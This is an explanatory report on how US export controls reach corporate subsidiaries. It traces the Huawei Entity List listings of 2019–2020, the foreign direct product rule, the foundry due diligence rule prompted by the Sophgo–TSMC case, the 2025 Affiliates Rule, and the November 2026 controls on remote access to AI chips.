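# Controlling a Firm Through Its Subsidiaries: US Export Rules from Huawei to AI Chips and Rented Computing Power

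## How US export controls decide whom a restriction covers

Export controls are rules that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can leave a country or be transferred between foreign parties. In the United States, the State Department controls weapons, the Treasury Department administers financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls most other restricted items, from machine tools to computer chips. BIS issues its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It has used them against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, since 2019, and to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China since 2022.

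Both efforts ran into the same difficulty. A large company usually consists of separately incorporated firms in many countries, and a restriction on one leaves the others free to buy unless it also covers them. BIS has tried naming the related firms one by one, counting ownership shares, checking where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters and, since November 2026, controlling remote use of data centers.

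### What the regulations reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly regulates movements of items. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country also counts. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, such as a Malaysian data center selling its servers to another company in Malaysia. BIS treats goods routed through a third country as exports to their final destination, so a crate that passes through Singapore on its way to Shenzhen is an export to China.

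These definitions apply to items "subject to the EAR", meaning items within BIS's jurisdiction. Jurisdiction depends on the item, whatever the seller's nationality. It covers everything physically inside the United States, American-made goods anywhere, and foreign-made goods with enough controlled American content. "Enough" generally means more than 25 percent of the product's value, or more than 10 percent if the goods are going to certain embargoed countries such as Iran. For some sensitive products, any amount is enough. A reseller in Singapore that has never done business in America can therefore need an American license to sell an American server to a customer in Vietnam.

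A sale does not need a license just because the item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An American-made stapler is subject to the EAR, but its maker can ship it almost anywhere without a license. A sale needs a license only when another provision requires one, and for a few buyers that requirement covers even ordinary goods such as staplers.

Some foreign-made goods are also subject to the EAR, which matters a great deal for chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI processors, has them made in Taiwan, and they can go from there to an Asian customer without entering the United States. BIS can still restrict these shipments under the foreign direct product rule. The rule can apply to a foreign-made good if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or an essential piece of equipment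 in that plant, is such a product. Nearly all advanced chips meet this test because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on some American tools or software. The rule has several versions, each with its own list of products and its own destinations or buyers. The version for AI chips applies to shipments to any country, and BIS kept that worldwide reach when it rewrote parts of the chip rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

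### Item, buyer and use

A sale can require a license because of the item and the country it is going to, because of the buyer, or because of what the buyer will do with the item. One shipment can be subject to all three requirements, and the seller has to comply with each.

Controls by item and destination start from the Commerce Control List, which assigns codes to sensitive goods. Advanced AI chips carry the code 3A090, and computers that contain them carry 4A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required licenses to send these products to three groups of countries. One is Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way.

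To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The bit length is the size of those numbers. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Counted this way, Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Regulators can add up the TPP of all the chips in a data center.

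End-user controls depend on who is buying or who else takes part in the sale. The best known is the Entity List, BIS's public list of foreign parties to which exports need a license.

End-use controls depend on what an item will be used for. Since October 2022, for example, BIS has required a license for certain items when the seller knows the items will go into a supercomputer in China, even if the buyer is on no list. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, also applies an end-use control to chips bound for overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and the other D:5 countries.

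End-use controls generally depend on the seller's "knowledge", because a buyer's purpose is harder to see than its address. In the EAR, the term is broader than in ordinary speech and includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoided finding out. A distributor that never asks why a two-month-old company wants a thousand servers can have knowledge in this sense. Such warning signs are called "red flags", and a seller who encounters one must inquire further before going ahead.

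Sales to listed parties follow a stricter principle. In the Federal Register (2025), the government's official daily journal, BIS reminded exporters that they face strict liability for unauthorized shipments, meaning a seller can be liable for shipping without a required license even if it did not know it needed one. The exporter therefore bears the risk when it is unclear who counts as the listed party.

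### What happens to an application

A seller who needs a license applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other departments under a policy announced in advance. Under a presumption of denial, BIS denies the application unless the applicant can show a reason for an exception. Under case-by-case review there is no default, and under a presumption of approval BIS approves by default.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved the H200 to case-by-case review, along with other chips that have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. Exporters must meet several conditions, including showing that the sales will not delay chip deliveries to American customers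 and having the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States.

The change covers only exports from the United States. Shipping the same chip to the same Chinese customer from a warehouse in Singapore is a reexport, so the presumption of denial still applies. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year under the new policy, because a presumption of denial discourages some companies from applying.

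### How a party gets on the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Entity List in February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation. BIS (2008) later adopted the much wider standard it uses today. The government may list a foreign party if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests.

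The standard for listing a company is lower than what a court would demand. Officials need facts they can point to, but they do not need a conviction or even a past violation, since a significant risk is enough. This also allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to list a company mainly for its connections. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates, on the ground that Huawei would otherwise use the affiliates to get around the restriction.

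The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body chaired by the Commerce Department, generally decides whom to list. Its other members are the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or modify an entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed. The law exempts these decisions from the public notice and comment that most US regulations go through, and BIS can make a listing effective before the rule appears in print.

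Each entry states the license requirement and the policy for reviewing applications. The requirement may cover only certain goods or everything subject to the EAR, in which case even a stapler needs a license. Huawei's entry covered everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security regulation on the list, the requirement applies when the listed party is a purchaser, intermediate recipient or end user, or has certain other roles in the transaction, and almost no license exceptions are available. A listed party can ask the committee in writing to remove it.

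Since 2024, BIS has also been able to list an address without a company name in limited circumstances, when several listed parties use the same premises or when BIS does not know the name of the party there. Sending the specified goods to any company at that address then requires a license.

### Where a listed company ends

How far an entry extends depends on corporate structure, and the terms are easiest to follow in an example. Here is an invented group:

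- Orchid Holdings, Beijing
  - Orchid Cloud, Beijing (Orchid Holdings owns 100 percent)
    - a Shanghai office of Orchid Cloud, which trades as "Blue Lantern"
  - Orchid Singapore (Orchid Holdings owns 100 percent)
    - Palm Data, Malaysia (Orchid Singapore owns 50 percent, a Malaysian property firm the other 50)

Orchid Holdings is the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. Orchid Cloud and Orchid Singapore are its subsidiaries, companies that it owns or controls. Palm Data is a joint venture, a company that two or more owners run together. All of them are affiliates, the general word for companies tied to one another by ownership. The Shanghai office, by contrast, is a branch, which means that it has no legal existence apart from Orchid Cloud, and any contract it signs is Orchid Cloud's contract.

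Suppose that BIS puts Orchid Cloud on the Entity List. Under what BIS calls the legally distinct standard, the listing also covers the Shanghai office, even though the list does not include the name Blue Lantern. BIS addressed this case in the Federal Register, saying that the restrictions apply to a branch operating under another name because it is not legally distinct from the listed company. The listing does not cover Orchid Singapore or Palm Data, which are separate legal persons, or Orchid Cloud's parent, Orchid Holdings. If BIS listed Orchid Holdings instead, the listing would not restrict Orchid Cloud's purchases, even though Orchid Holdings owns all of Orchid Cloud and is in the same city.

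A seller may supply Orchid Singapore without an Entity List license, but not if the goods are on their way to Orchid Cloud, because the listed company is then the end user. The legally distinct standard therefore depends heavily on sellers to find out where goods will end up. BIS acknowledged in 2025 that it had been relying on their diligence, concluded that this was not adequate protection, and replaced the standard with the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listing to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. Within weeks the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the new rule, at first for one year, which put the legally distinct standard back in force.

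The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it attempted the change because a listed company can create new foreign companies and buy through them. The agency had often responded by publishing another rule that listed the additional affiliates, after which the company could create more. This puts the regulator at a disadvantage, because registering a company is a routine filing in most countries, while each addition to the list requires facts, a committee vote and a published rule. The *Entity List* identifies businesses, research institutes, government bodies, individuals and other legal persons by name, so it cannot include a company that did not exist when the committee met.

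AI developers have a second way around the controls, which doesn't require a new company. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, but developers can rent it remotely instead of owning the chips. If a data center in Malaysia lawfully buys the processors and keeps them, engineers in Beijing can rent time on them over a network without any listed company buying a chip or any chip going to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its remote-access rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stating that the purpose was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls on shipments.

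## Naming subsidiaries one by one: Huawei, 2019 to 2020

On May 15, 2019, the US Commerce Department announced that it would put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei was the world's largest producer of telecommunications equipment, with subsidiaries in dozens of countries that could buy American chips, software and parts. Under the legally distinct standard, listing only the headquarters company in Shenzhen would have left the subsidiaries free to keep buying. BIS therefore also listed 68 affiliates, and added 84 more over the next 15 months.

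### The rule of May 16, 2019

The rule took effect the day after the announcement, five days before it appeared in the Federal Register. For every company it listed, sellers needed a license to supply anything subject to the EAR, and BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial. Goods already aboard a carrier on May 16 to fill an actual order could still go through.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorted the 68 affiliates into 26 destinations, listing Hong Kong and Taiwan separately from mainland China. Mainland China had 35 of the affiliates, Hong Kong had six, and the other 27 were in places as far apart as Jamaica and Madagascar. Most were what a seller would expect, such as national subsidiaries with Huawei in the name, or HiSilicon, the group's chip designer. But BIS also named a training school, a small-loans company and two firms in the British Virgin Islands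 called Proven Glory and Proven Honour. An exporter could not have known from those last two names that it was dealing with Huawei. A list is practical because a clerk can check a customer's name against it in seconds without knowing who owns whom.

News reports put the number of affiliates at 70. Stratfor's *China, U.S.: Commerce Department Places Huawei on Blacklist* (2019) credited Reuters with that figure, and The Jerusalem Post attributed it to the Commerce Department. The department's own press release, *Department of Commerce Announces the Addition of Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd* (2019), mentions "its affiliates" without counting them. The rule lists 68 names, and BIS has repeated that number ever since. Neither the press release nor the rule explains the difference. The most likely explanation is that reporters had an early or rounded count before they could read the rule. Counting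 Huawei itself gives 69, which is also a common figure.

### Listing companies that nobody had accused

For Huawei itself, the End-User Review Committee cited a 13-count indictment of the company in federal court in New York. Prosecutors accused Huawei of causing goods, technology and banking services to go from the United States to Iran without the Treasury's permission, and of conspiring with an affiliate in Iran to obstruct the Treasury office that runs the sanctions. No court had yet tested these accusations, but the listing standard is only "reasonable cause to believe."

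The committee listed the affiliates without finding that each had done something wrong. It found that they posed a significant risk of becoming involved in such activities "due to their relationship with Huawei", and that without a license requirement Huawei would probably use them to get around its own listing. It again cited the indictment, which alleged that at least one foreign affiliate took part in the crimes, and that Huawei and affiliates acting for it had deceived American investigators.

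BIS inferred from the alleged conduct of a few affiliates that every affiliate it could name posed a risk, and it gave no facts specific to the company in Jamaica or the one in Madagascar. The law firm Covington's *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019) described the alleged involvement of affiliates as the basis for listing all 68, which makes it sound as though BIS judged them more individually than it did.

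One objection is that this treats a local sales office as a suspect because of its owner. The usual answer is that listing is a precaution that imposes a licensing requirement, not a penalty, and that a listed company can ask to be removed. A harder problem is that if the relationship with Huawei creates the risk, it creates the same risk in a subsidiary that BIS overlooked or that Huawei set up the following week. Yet those companies remained free to buy. Covington told its clients this and advised them to take extra care with unlisted Huawei affiliates in case the goods ended up with a listed one. BIS applied its reasoning to unlisted subsidiaries only in 2025, with the Affiliates Rule.

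Huawei opposed the decision in its *Media Statement Regarding the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2019). It predicted heavy losses for its American suppliers, said tens of thousands of American jobs would be affected, and promised to seek remedies.

### A softened start and two more batches

Four days after the listing took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed any seller to do certain kinds of business with the 69 listed companies for 90 days without applying for a license. Sellers could maintain networks already in operation under contracts signed by May 16 and send software updates to Huawei phones already on the market. They could also tell Huawei about security flaws and work with its engineers in the bodies that write 5G standards. New business still needed an ordinary license.

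The permission existed mainly for Huawei's customers, some of whom were American. According to the US Rural Wireless Association, as many as a quarter of rural American carriers had Huawei equipment in their networks. BIS extended the license to November 18, 2019, and began requiring the Huawei company receiving the goods, rather than the exporter, to certify that the shipment qualified (JD Supra, 2019). More extensions followed, the last of which ran to August 13, 2020 (Federal Register, *Temporary General License*, 2020).

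BIS asked the public whether to continue the license and received 25 comments. All 13 from companies and trade associations supported it. The other 12, from individuals and anonymous writers, were highly critical of Huawei and wanted the license ended. BIS let it lapse but permanently kept the permission to share security research. Because the government had suspended part of the listing during the first 15 months, that period is a poor test of what a strict listing does to a company.

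The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 46 more Huawei affiliates in 23 destinations, effective August 19, 2019, on the same reasoning as before. They included Huawei companies in Australia, France, India, Italy and Mexico, the British firm Centre for Integrated Photonics, and more HiSilicon entities.

BIS gave 27 of the 46 their own entries and put the other 19 under Huawei's entry. It also moved three Chinese affiliates that it had listed separately in May to Huawei's entry. As a result, Huawei and its affiliates now accounted for 115 listed companies (1 + 68 + 46) but only 93 entries (69 + 27 − 3).

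A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) added another 38 affiliates in 21 destinations, bringing the total to 153 companies including Huawei itself. Of the 38, 22 were units of Huawei Cloud, the group's computing-rental business, in places such as Singapore, Brazil, South Africa and Thailand, and 12 were "OpenLabs" named after places such as Cairo and Bangkok.

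Naming subsidiaries one by one is slow. BIS took 15 months to name Huawei's cloud units, the part of the company most likely to want large numbers of servers. Until then, any cloud unit that was separately incorporated could buy servers for itself without an Entity List license.

### Why foreign-made chips stayed available

The listing's limited scope was a bigger problem than the missing names. A listing applies only to items subject to the EAR, and the chips that mattered most to Huawei were not. HiSilicon designed the processors for Huawei's phones, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading contract chipmaker, made them in Taiwan. A chip made there contains almost no American parts, so it falls far below the usual 25 percent threshold for American content, even if it was designed with American software and made on American machines.

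The foreign direct product rule already existed, but it covered only narrow classes of product, such as those controlled for national security reasons. It did not cover ordinary phone processors, so TSMC could still make HiSilicon's chips a year after HiSilicon was added to the Entity List.

In May 2020 BIS wrote a version of the rule for Huawei alone. It published the text in the Federal Register (2020) and attached it to the Entity List as a footnote, so that the new control applied to every listed company whose entry carried the footnote. At that point these were Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. The footnote covered two kinds of foreign-made item:

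- An item that a listed Huawei company had produced or developed with specified American technology or software. A chip design that HiSilicon drew up with American design software was an example, so the design itself came under the EAR.
- An item made from a Huawei design in a foreign plant, where the plant or an essential piece of its equipment was itself the product of specified American technology or software. BIS counted testing equipment as essential. This covered the finished chips.

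A seller needed a license if it knew such an item was going to one of the footnoted companies. BIS let factories ship chips already in production on May 15 until midnight on September 14, 2020.

The May rule depended on who had designed the chip, so Huawei could no longer have its own processor made in Taiwan but could still buy a processor that another company had designed, even one made in the same factory on the same machines. Public comments on the rule pointed this out. BIS was also concerned that Huawei was using the foundries' own design rules, the specifications a chip must follow to suit a production process, to get chips made that the EAR did not cover.

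The August 2020 rule removed the condition about design. A chip made with the specified American equipment now needed a license, whoever designed it, if the seller knew that it would go into, or help to make, any part or equipment that a listed Huawei company produced, purchased or ordered. It also needed a license if a listed Huawei company was a party to the sale in any role. *Expansion of U.S. Huawei Restrictions*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, draws the same contrast between the two versions. *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, stresses how many ordinary off-the-shelf products the August rule covered.

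The example in the table is a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American tools. The chip has little American content, and no other control applies to it.

| Who designs the chip and who gets it | Before May 15, 2020 | From May 15, 2020 | From August 17, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon designs it for Huawei | No license | License | License |
| Another company designs it and sells it to Huawei | No license | No license | License |
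| Another company designs it and sells it to a supplier, who builds it into a camera module that Huawei has ordered | No license | No license | License |

The last row marks the largest change. The supplier in that example may have no ownership tie to Huawei. The rule now depended on where the chip would end up, so Huawei gained nothing by putting an independent company between itself and the factory. One commenter asked how a chipmaker could look that deeply into its customers' supply chains. BIS pointed to its definition of "knowledge" and its guidance on knowing one's customer, leaving the seller to do the checking.

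BIS refused most other requests. An industry association wanted an exemption for older technology, such as radio and signal chips made on production processes available since 2011 or earlier, but BIS said it needed to review every transaction. Its one concession was to consider applications case by case for foreign-made items that could support only equipment below the 5G level.

The new control still depended on which Huawei companies were listed. An unlisted subsidiary that bought chips for its own products remained outside it unless a listed company was somewhere in the supply chain. In practice this gap had shrunk a great deal, because nearly all of Huawei's phones, base stations and servers involved a listed company.

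### What happened to Huawei's business

Changes in Huawei's sales lined up much more closely with the chip rules than with the listing. Its annual reports show that revenue rose 19 percent to about 859 billion yuan in 2019, the year BIS listed it, and reached 891 billion in 2020. The research firm Canalys ranked Huawei as the world's largest smartphone seller in the second quarter of 2020, about a year after the listing.

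Huawei's supply of chips then ended. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in July 2020 that the company had taken no new orders from Huawei since May 15 and would not ship to it after September 14. Huawei's revenue fell almost 29 percent in 2021, to 637 billion yuan, and the division that sells phones lost about half its revenue. Market researchers estimate that Huawei's phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to 189 million in 2020 and roughly 35 million in 2021.

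The timing is good evidence that the controls hurt Huawei mainly by cutting off foreign-made chips, though other factors mattered too. The temporary general license had softened the restrictions in the first year, and Huawei had stockpiled parts. Losing Google's apps on new phones had also hurt it badly outside China from 2019 on. Some of the fall in 2021 came from Huawei's sale of one of its two phone brands.

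Huawei's Honor brand sold cheaper phones, mostly to younger buyers, and shipped more than 70 million a year. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor to a new company in Shenzhen backed by more than 30 of the brand's dealers and agents. Huawei said it was selling because of a shortage of components, and that it would keep no shares in Honor and have no part in running it. Subtracting 70 million phones from Huawei's 2020 total, a generous correction for the sale, leaves about 119 million. Even from that lower base, Huawei's remaining phone business shrank by some 70 percent in 2021.

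Within months of the sale, Honor had supply agreements with Qualcomm, Intel and other chip companies that could not freely sell to Huawei. In August 2021 a group of Republican members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department to list Honor as well, arguing that the sale was a way around the controls. The Washington Post reported the next month that the four departments deciding the question had split evenly. Since the committee needs a majority to add a company, the tie left Honor off the list.

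An ownership rule would not have settled the case either, because Huawei no longer held any shares in Honor. The dispute was over whether staff, technology and habits of cooperation still tied the two companies together, which outsiders could not easily show.

Licenses also weakened the restrictions. BIS approved 113 licenses for sales to Huawei, worth $61 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021, according to documents that a House committee released in October 2021. It granted 69 percent of the applications it decided, despite its presumption of denial. The high approval rate is probably due largely to BIS's looser treatment of technology below 5G. Qualcomm, for example, received permission in November 2020 to sell Huawei 4G phone chips, and Huawei's next flagship phones were 4G models. The $61 billion overstates actual sales, since a license permits sales that may never take place.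 In May 2024 the department withdrew some of the remaining licenses, including ones that had let Intel and Qualcomm supply chips for Huawei's laptops and phones.

By then Huawei had found another manufacturer. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor Huawei had designed and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, had made on a 7-nanometer process. Smaller nanometer figures denote more advanced generations of manufacturing technology. SMIC was about two generations behind TSMC, but the phone sold well in China, and Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024. The restrictions had set Huawei back several years and eliminated most of its phone business abroad. They had also given it a strong reason to help build a Chinese supply chain that American rules only partly cover.

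### Huawei's AI chips in 2026

The same supply chain now makes Huawei the main Chinese competitor to Nvidia. TSMC made the first generation of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, and SMIC took over after the 2020 cutoff.

At its annual conference in Shanghai on September 17, 2026, Huawei said it would release two new AI chips in 2027, the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The analyst Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the version for training AI models would arrive three quarters earlier than previously scheduled, and that Huawei's plans now run to 2029. Huawei also presented a design for linking a million processors. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) described the company's ambition as replacing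 Nvidia in China and competing with it abroad.

Huawei's weak point is the number of chips it can make. Peddie reported that the company admitted at the same conference that it cannot meet demand. Earlier estimates of its output differ. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of one model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. That was roughly double the 2025 figure, which would put 2025 output well above Kessler's maximum. By either estimate, a supply of good chips from a foreign factory would have been extremely valuable to Huawei, and it appears to have had one for a time.

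### Sophgo and TSMC

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes apart electronics to study them, found a piece of silicon made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. Reuters reported that TSMC had matched the silicon to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, the maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and notified the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, and the reports did not establish how the silicon reached Huawei.

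In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote that government officials had told the institute that TSMC made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. A die is the piece of silicon that goes into a packaged chip, and the Ascend 910C uses two. Two million dies would therefore be enough for up to a million 910Cs before any losses in assembly, or five times what Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. The officials are unnamed, so the figure is best taken as an indication of scale.

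If the reports are right, none of the controls in force stopped the orders. Sophgo was not on the Entity List, and there was no sign that Huawei owned it, so an ownership test would not have caught it. The August 2020 rule did cover chips destined for Huawei's products, but it depended on what TSMC knew, and TSMC knew only what its customer had told it. The controls on advanced AI chips going to China applied to any buyer, but they depended on the chip's performance, and TSMC relied on the designer for that information too.

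The government first dealt with companies individually. In November 2024 the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, according to Reuters, and in January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List. The government then changed the rules for every contract chipmaker.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) took effect on January 16, 2025, with compliance required from January 31. It deals with foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and with the separate firms that package and test those chips. According to BIS, a foundry often cannot tell from the design file how powerful a chip is, and its contract may forbid it to look. If another firm does the packaging,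 a customer can order a die that stays under the limits and have it assembled into a product that exceeds them. BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors, but it later concluded that chips with fewer could also exceed the performance limits. It also reported persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

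The solution was to reverse the starting assumption. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or better is a restricted AI chip for data centers, which needs a license, unless the chip qualifies in one of these ways:

- A trusted company designed it. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Until April 13, 2026, it also accepted designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, as long as they were not located in China or another D:5 country, had no ultimate parent with headquarters in one, and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
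- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for products without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.
- One of 24 approved packaging firms makes the same attestation.

BIS chose a method of counting transistors that leaves the customer little to misstate. The foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimeter:

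approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

Suppose a die measures 600 square millimeters and the process can fit 90 million transistors into each square millimeter. The count is 54 billion, regardless of how many transistors the designer claims the die has, so the presumption stands and the foundry needs a license.

A company in Sophgo's position would have struggled to satisfy the rule, because a firm headquartered in China could not be a trusted designer and a large AI die would exceed the transistor limit. The foundry did not need to discover any link to Huawei, which was the main advance over the listings of 2019 and 2020. Instead of spending 15 months compiling names of companies to keep out, as it had then, BIS compiled a much shorter list of approved companies and treated every unknown designer as suspect until someone vouched for it or for the chip.

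The scheme burdens legitimate designers. Foundries had to send BIS quarterly reports on unapproved designers in Taiwan and allied countries, with a completed vetting form on which any unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag. After April 13, 2026, these designers had to apply for approval and could keep their status for only 180 days while they waited. BIS changed parts of the scheme again in its November 2026 rule. The scheme still relies on foundries to find out who a designer's ultimate parent is, which a front company registered in Taiwan would have a strong reason to hide.

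## Counting ownership: the Affiliates Rule of 2025

Eight months after the foundry rule, BIS expanded the Entity List through the Affiliates Rule. From September 29, 2025, a listing applied to the named company and to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule that November, at first for one year, but has not withdrawn it.

BIS adopted the rule because a listed company could evade its listing by creating a new company, which BIS then needed another rule to list. The agency said in the Federal Register that it wanted to reduce "piecemeal regulatory activity", and it called the old standard "a significant loophole" in its press release, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). Matt Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, had complained earlier that year about how easily a listed company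 could set up a different subsidiary, according to Kharon (2025), a company that sells ownership data.

In 2019 BIS had reasoned that a tie to Huawei was enough to make an affiliate a risk. The Affiliates Rule applies that inference to every listed entity, without requiring the End-User Review Committee to consider the affiliates. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, objected that the Entity List is supposed to rest on specific facts about each company. It asked BIS to look for evidence that goods had leaked between listed companies and their affiliates, and to apply the ownership test only to listed companies with such a record, marking their entries with a footnote. The rule instead restricts every affiliate above the ownership threshold and lets the committee exempt one that poses no significant risk.

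### The Treasury rule that BIS copied

BIS took the 50 percent test from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs financial sanctions. When OFAC puts a person or company on its main sanctions list, Americans must freeze that party's property and generally stop dealing with it. In February 2008 OFAC announced that a sanctioned party has an interest in the property of any company that it owns 50 percent or more of. Americans therefore had to treat the company as sanctioned even if it was not listed itself.

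For six years, sanctioned owners could avoid this rule by splitting a company between them. Until August 2014, according to the law firm White & Case, OFAC informally advised that it did not add the stakes of several sanctioned owners together. Two sanctioned businessmen with 30 percent each could therefore own most of a company that Americans were free to trade with. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) ended that by adding their stakes together.

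BIS argued that exporters could adopt a familiar test more easily than a new one, because they should already have been checking their customers' owners for sanctions purposes. The US-China Business Council, whose members are around 270 American companies that do business in China, replied that the Treasury's sanctions framework does not translate to export controls (USCBC (2025)).

The most basic difference between the OFAC and BIS rules is their purpose. OFAC wants to freeze a sanctioned person's wealth, and a shareholding is wealth, so counting shares measures what OFAC cares about. BIS wants to predict whether a server sold to one company will end up with another. A large shareholding makes that more likely, but it is only indirect evidence.

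OFAC's rule generally applies to Americans and to dealings that touch the United States, while BIS's applies to the goods wherever they are sold. If a German distributor sells an American-made pump to a factory in Thailand, the distributor has to know who owns the factory, even if no American takes part in the sale. The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that many foreign companies would stop using American parts rather than keep checking who owns their customers. The BIS rule forbids less, however, because it covers only goods, software and technology subject to the EAR, whereas OFAC's covers nearly all business with the sanctioned party.

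BIS adds together the stakes of owners on the Entity List, owners on its list of military end users, and owners that OFAC has sanctioned under any of fifteen programs. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), a law firm's briefing, gives the example of a company in which an Entity List party holds 30 percent and a listed military end user holds 20 percent. Together they reach 50 percent, so the company is restricted. OFAC, by contrast, does not add the stakes of owners under full blocking sanctions to those of owners under lighter ones.

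### How the test works

An exporter applies the test to each foreign company that takes part in a sale, in four steps:

1. Check where the company is incorporated. The rule does not cover companies incorporated in the United States, whoever owns them.
2. Find the owners that are on one of the three lists, or that the rule already covers because of their own owners.
3. Add up the percentages those owners hold. If the total is 50 or more, the rule covers the company.
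4. Apply the license terms of the strictest of those owners.

The exemption for American companies has less effect than it appears to, because a sale from one company in Texas to another is not an export. If the buyer then ships the goods to its listed parent in China, that shipment still needs a license.

In the second step, a company that the rule covers counts as a restricted owner of the companies below it, so the restriction passes down a chain of ownership. In the invented Orchid group, suppose that BIS lists only Orchid Holdings, the ultimate parent. The rule also covers Orchid Cloud and Orchid Singapore, which are wholly owned, and Palm Data in Malaysia, because Orchid Singapore holds 50 percent of it. Without the rule, BIS would have to list all four companies to restrict them.

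If BIS instead lists only Orchid Cloud, the rule covers no other company, because Orchid Cloud owns none. Restrictions pass down to subsidiaries, not up to parents or across to sister companies. BIS advises caution in dealing with the parent of a listed entity, but a seller can still supply Orchid Holdings or Orchid Singapore without an Entity List license unless the goods are destined for Orchid Cloud. The rule's reach therefore depends heavily on which company in a group BIS chose to list, and BIS often made that choice years before ownership mattered.

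The rule makes an exception for addresses that BIS lists without a company name. A company that merely operates at such an address does not pass the restriction on to its subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS had in mind the offices of corporate secretarial firms, where many unrelated companies may be registered.

The rule also changed how listings apply to branches abroad. BIS explained in September 2025 that a listing had previously covered a company's offices only in the country under which it was listed, except for three entries that applied worldwide. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, for example, could buy American goods unless the seller had information that they were for the Chinese company. Under the Affiliates Rule, every listing applies in all foreign countries. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* found this change only in an explanatory table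 and invited readers to point out where it appears in the regulation itself.

The suspension has not clarified the Malaysian office's position. The November 2025 update of BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) treats branches as part of the listed company and applies listings regardless of location. That is hard to reconcile with the account of the old standard that BIS gave six weeks earlier. A careful seller would assume that sales to the office need a license.

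### Worked examples

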